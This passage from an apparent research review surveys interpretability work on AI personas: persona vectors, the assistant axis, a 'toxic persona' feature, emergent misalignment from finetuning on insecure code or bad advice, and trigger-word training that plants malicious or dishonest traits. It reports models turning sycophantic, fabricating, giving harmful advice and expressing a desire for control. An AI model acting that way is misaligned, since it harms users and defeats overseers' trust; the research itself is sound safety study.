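In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for such directions. Given a trait and a short description of it, their system writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases. They tested it on two small open models, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. Steering along each direction produced the expected behaviour. Activity along these directions before a response began could also be used to predict which trait the model would show.

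Training moved models along these vectors, sometimes several at once. Finetuning on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more inclined to make things up. The researchers could also estimate in advance how much a training example would strengthen a trait. For example, training on real conversations selected for their high sycophancy scores made the model more sycophantic than training on random conversations did. Some of the selected conversations, such as requests for romantic role-play, contained no obvious flattery.

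The researchers then steered a model towards the evil vector during training and stopped steering afterwards. This limited how evil the model became, apparently because the steering had already produced the change that training would otherwise have made to the weights. Steering away from a trait during training seems to have the opposite effect. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

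It is less clear whether traits are independent of each other. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for the five main traits of human personality are nearly at right angles, and that steering one trait does not change another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that persona vectors in other studies are not at right angles and shift together during finetuning.

### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that represents the assistant as a whole. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main dimensions along which the roles differed. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation, depending on the model.

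The largest dimension was very similar in all three models, with roles like evaluator and reviewer at one end and fantastical or theatrical characters at the other. The ordinary assistant was near one end of this dimension and closer to the middle on the others. The researchers therefore defined the assistant axis as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for all the roles.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unsteered Qwen model named the lab that developed it, but the steered version said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks. In base models, which have no assistant yet, steering along the same axis produced helpful human professionals such as therapists and consultants. Post-training therefore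 seems to have built the assistant partly from characters the model had already learned, as the persona selection model would predict.

In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end, but they drifted away from it when users were emotionally distressed or asked about the model's nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position. The drift could be one character responding differently to different people, or a switch between characters.

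To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues changed the activations only when they fell below a threshold τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* has a length of one. The formula raises the projection to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

However, a position on the axis does not identify a character. Playing an angel put a model about as far from the assistant as playing a demon did, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Similarly, Pell and a lavish, tactful version of it could be equally assistant-like. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore uses a similar axis only as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the assistant's persona.

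The measurement also depends on which model's activations researchers use and on the language. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), one finetuned model had moved away from the assistant by 0.06 standard deviations when measured with a fixed reference model's activations, but by 0.63 when measured with its own. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.62 between the Chinese and English axes in a Qwen3 model. A developer who checked Pell only with an English axis could miss a change in its Chinese conversations.

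### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment without choosing the traits in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and obtained 2.1 million features. They then compared each feature's average activity before and after finetuning the model on insecure code or obviously bad advice. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.

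The strongest feature responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the finetuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one compared, whether the training data concerned health, law, cars or code. The feature was selected from a thousand candidates, so its ability to cause misalignment is to be expected, but its success across such different datasets suggests a common mechanism.

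This feature doesn't account for all the misbehaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The misconduct also differed by dataset. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any of these patterns. The finetuned models seem to have acquired related but different bad characters. Several of the ten features, such as the one for understatement, may represent a tone more than a character.

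The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Behavioural tests could therefore miss the early stages of a change in character.

Retraining the insecure-code model on correct health advice suppressed its broadly misaligned character more thoroughly than its habit of writing insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the model's misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

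### Why a general solution may be easier to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) simplified the problem by producing emergent misalignment with very small changes to a model. As Wang and colleagues report, a LoRA adapter of rank one on a single weight matrix was enough. Such an adapter turns a layer's input *x* into an additional output

(*a*·*x*)*b*

The vector *b* is a fixed direction in the activations, and *a*·*x* determines how strongly the adapter pushes the activations along it for a given input. If *b* makes a model harmful, the model becomes broadly harmful when *a* responds to nearly every prompt, but harmful only on medical questions when *a* responds only to those.

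Suppose, with invented numbers, that every question's *x* is the sum of a part of length 3 common to all questions and a part of length 1 for its subject, with all these parts at right angles to one another. If the training data contains only medical questions, the most efficient *a* points along the sum of the common and medical parts. With a length of 1, this *a* gives a push of √10, or about 3.2, on medical questions and about 2.8 on questions about anything else. An *a* of the same length along the medical part alone would affect only medical questions, but its push would be 1, so its weights would have to be about three times as large to have the same effect.

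In this example, the general solution is easier because the training data never requires the model to behave well on other subjects. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Drake and Eberstadt, argue similarly that in real models broad misalignment is the solution with the lower training loss. Rules tied to particular cues are therefore not always the easiest to learn. If every article about Pell's thrift concerned household appliances, Pell might still economise elsewhere because nothing in its training discouraged it.

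Counterexamples change this by confining the trait to a cue. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 examples in which a trigger word preceded a malicious, sycophantic or dishonest answer, and 500 with no trigger and a good answer. The models then showed the trait strongly after the trigger and hardly at all without it, as with the tagged Hitler persona. Finding *b* inside Pell would show that the model can be candid, but the developer would also need to know whether *a* responds to the overnight job.

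How much a model can change in training also matters. Drake and Eberstadt finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. At rank 1, 10.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1.3% at rank 64. Over the same range, the rate of insecure code rose unevenly from 1.4% to 5.4%. In their main comparison, finetuning all the weights left the misalignment rate at 0.3% and moved the model slightly away from the misaligned persona. They think a restricted model uses a persona it already has, while a less restricted one can build a separate mechanism for the task.

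Smaller Qwen models didn't show the same peak at low rank, and bad medical advice made the 32-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned about 22% of the time even when the researchers finetuned all its weights. The peak may therefore not be general enough to give a developer reason to teach Pell's values with small adapters.

### How widely models share a direction

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied data in their study of emergent misalignment.

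| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and the aesthetic tastes written as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

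The directions were similar when the data had a similar format, and much less similar otherwise. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed the model's own direction, that rate fell to 1.3%, but when they instead removed the direction found in the insecure-code model, it rose to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also added a few random tokens to the end of each question. This hardly changes the meaning, but a question's average harmfulness score varied with the tokens by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. One would expect a character to be less sensitive to such additions. A direction fitted to the particular training data predicted these changes better than the shared misalignment direction did.

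Another proposed sign of a new persona is an abrupt turn in the adapter's weights during training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao and colleagues saw such a turn when they first trained a model on risky financial advice, but not when they trained it on risky advice again after training it on good advice. They conclude that these internal signs do not consistently track misaligned behaviour.

### From a direction to a persona

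Two models can have similar misalignment directions without sharing a character. Suppose their directions are *t* + *p* and *t* + *q*, where *t* represents a hostile tone and *p* and *q* represent unrelated bad traits. If *t* has length 2, *p* and *q* each have length 1, and all three are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.8. That is as high as many of the reported figures, though the models share only their tone.

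Cosines can also be high because activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, so almost any two differences point partly the same way. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this when they compared the misaligned personas of a base model and its chat version. The cosine fell from about 0.80 to 0.31, which still indicates some shared content.

Separate directions, however, do not rule out a coherent persona. Suppose Pell has directions *f* for frugality and *c* for candour, at right angles to each other, and its activations contain *z*(*f* + *c*), so both traits rise and fall with *z*. Steering along *f* alone would leave candour unchanged, as in the experiments in *PERSONA*, even if an earlier layer sets *z* from a single representation of Pell's character. The nearly perpendicular directions that Weckauff and colleagues found for harmful conduct and self-assessment therefore do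 not rule out a coherent persona either.

As in the behavioural tests, evidence of a coherent persona requires the traits to change together, and inside the network a researcher can check whether one intervention affects all of them. The test also has to rule out general damage, because a model with persona-model collapse might lose several traits at once even if they never belonged to one character. Finding a direction with a large effect is not enough either. Removing the refusal direction changes how a model handles many kinds of request, but it doesn't show that the model's values are connected.

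### Values taught through documents

The main studies of persona vectors, the assistant axis and misaligned personas used prompts or chat data, not documents about a character's values. Two experiments discussed earlier examined document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when their model exploited quite different biases. Kumar and colleagues steered their models along persona directions, but this barely changed how much money the models sent. Neither experiment tested whether several values depended on the same representation.

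Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, studied models trained on documents that described an AI with an unusual trait, such as concern for animals or a tendency to promote itself. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to find out which companies, people and products the models treated as real, not to look for values.

Their results show why it would be difficult to find Pell's character just by comparing activations before and after training. After document training, a chat version of Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Its preferences between unrelated things also became much less definite. Much of the change inside such a model may therefore have nothing to do with the intended trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the activations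 of narrowly finetuned models, including document-trained ones, reveal the subject of their training data, so a direction that seems to represent Pell's character might mostly represent washing machines.

Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. The resulting model assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, this method also greatly weakened the intended traits until further training on chats.

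An experiment on values could reuse the three copies from the behavioural tests (Pell, the version divided among unrelated assistants, and the lavish, tactful and brisk character) and add a control copy trained on unrelated articles. All four would start from the same base model and have the same chat training. The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Use the control copy to find a direction for each trait, including traits the articles left out. The control copy has never read about Pell, so these directions can't contain the subjects of the articles.
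2. Measure how far each of the other copies has moved along every direction, in situations such as the overnight job. A move towards Pell's unmentioned traits would suggest that the model had inferred more than the articles described.
3. Remove one trait's direction at a time and measure the effect on the model's behaviour, with random directions and directions for tone as controls.

Let *M*ᵢⱼ be the fall in trait *i* when the researcher removes the direction for trait *j*. If the traits are separate habits, *M*ᵢⱼ should be large only when *i* = *j*. Suppose removing the frugality direction lowers candor by 20 percentage points in Pell but only 3 in the copy that read about unrelated assistants. That would be good evidence that reading about a single character had connected the two traits.

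Even if the other entries were close to zero, Pell could be coherent, because the traits might have separate directions that one mechanism controls. The researcher should therefore repeat the test at earlier layers and check whether the projections for frugality and candour both fall when Pell works under another name.

Researchers could run a smaller version now, because Minder and colleagues have released their models, including pretraining checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors from very early checkpoints can still steer the finished model, so it should be possible to follow a character through training. Researchers could find a direction by comparing the activations for the reflections with those for reflections in the same style but with different values, which would remove most of the effect of style. If persona binding is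 real, post-training on answers in the persona's voice should move the early model's assistant along this direction, much more than post-training on the original dataset answers does. Removing the direction should then also remove most of the early model's advantage on the moral dilemmas.
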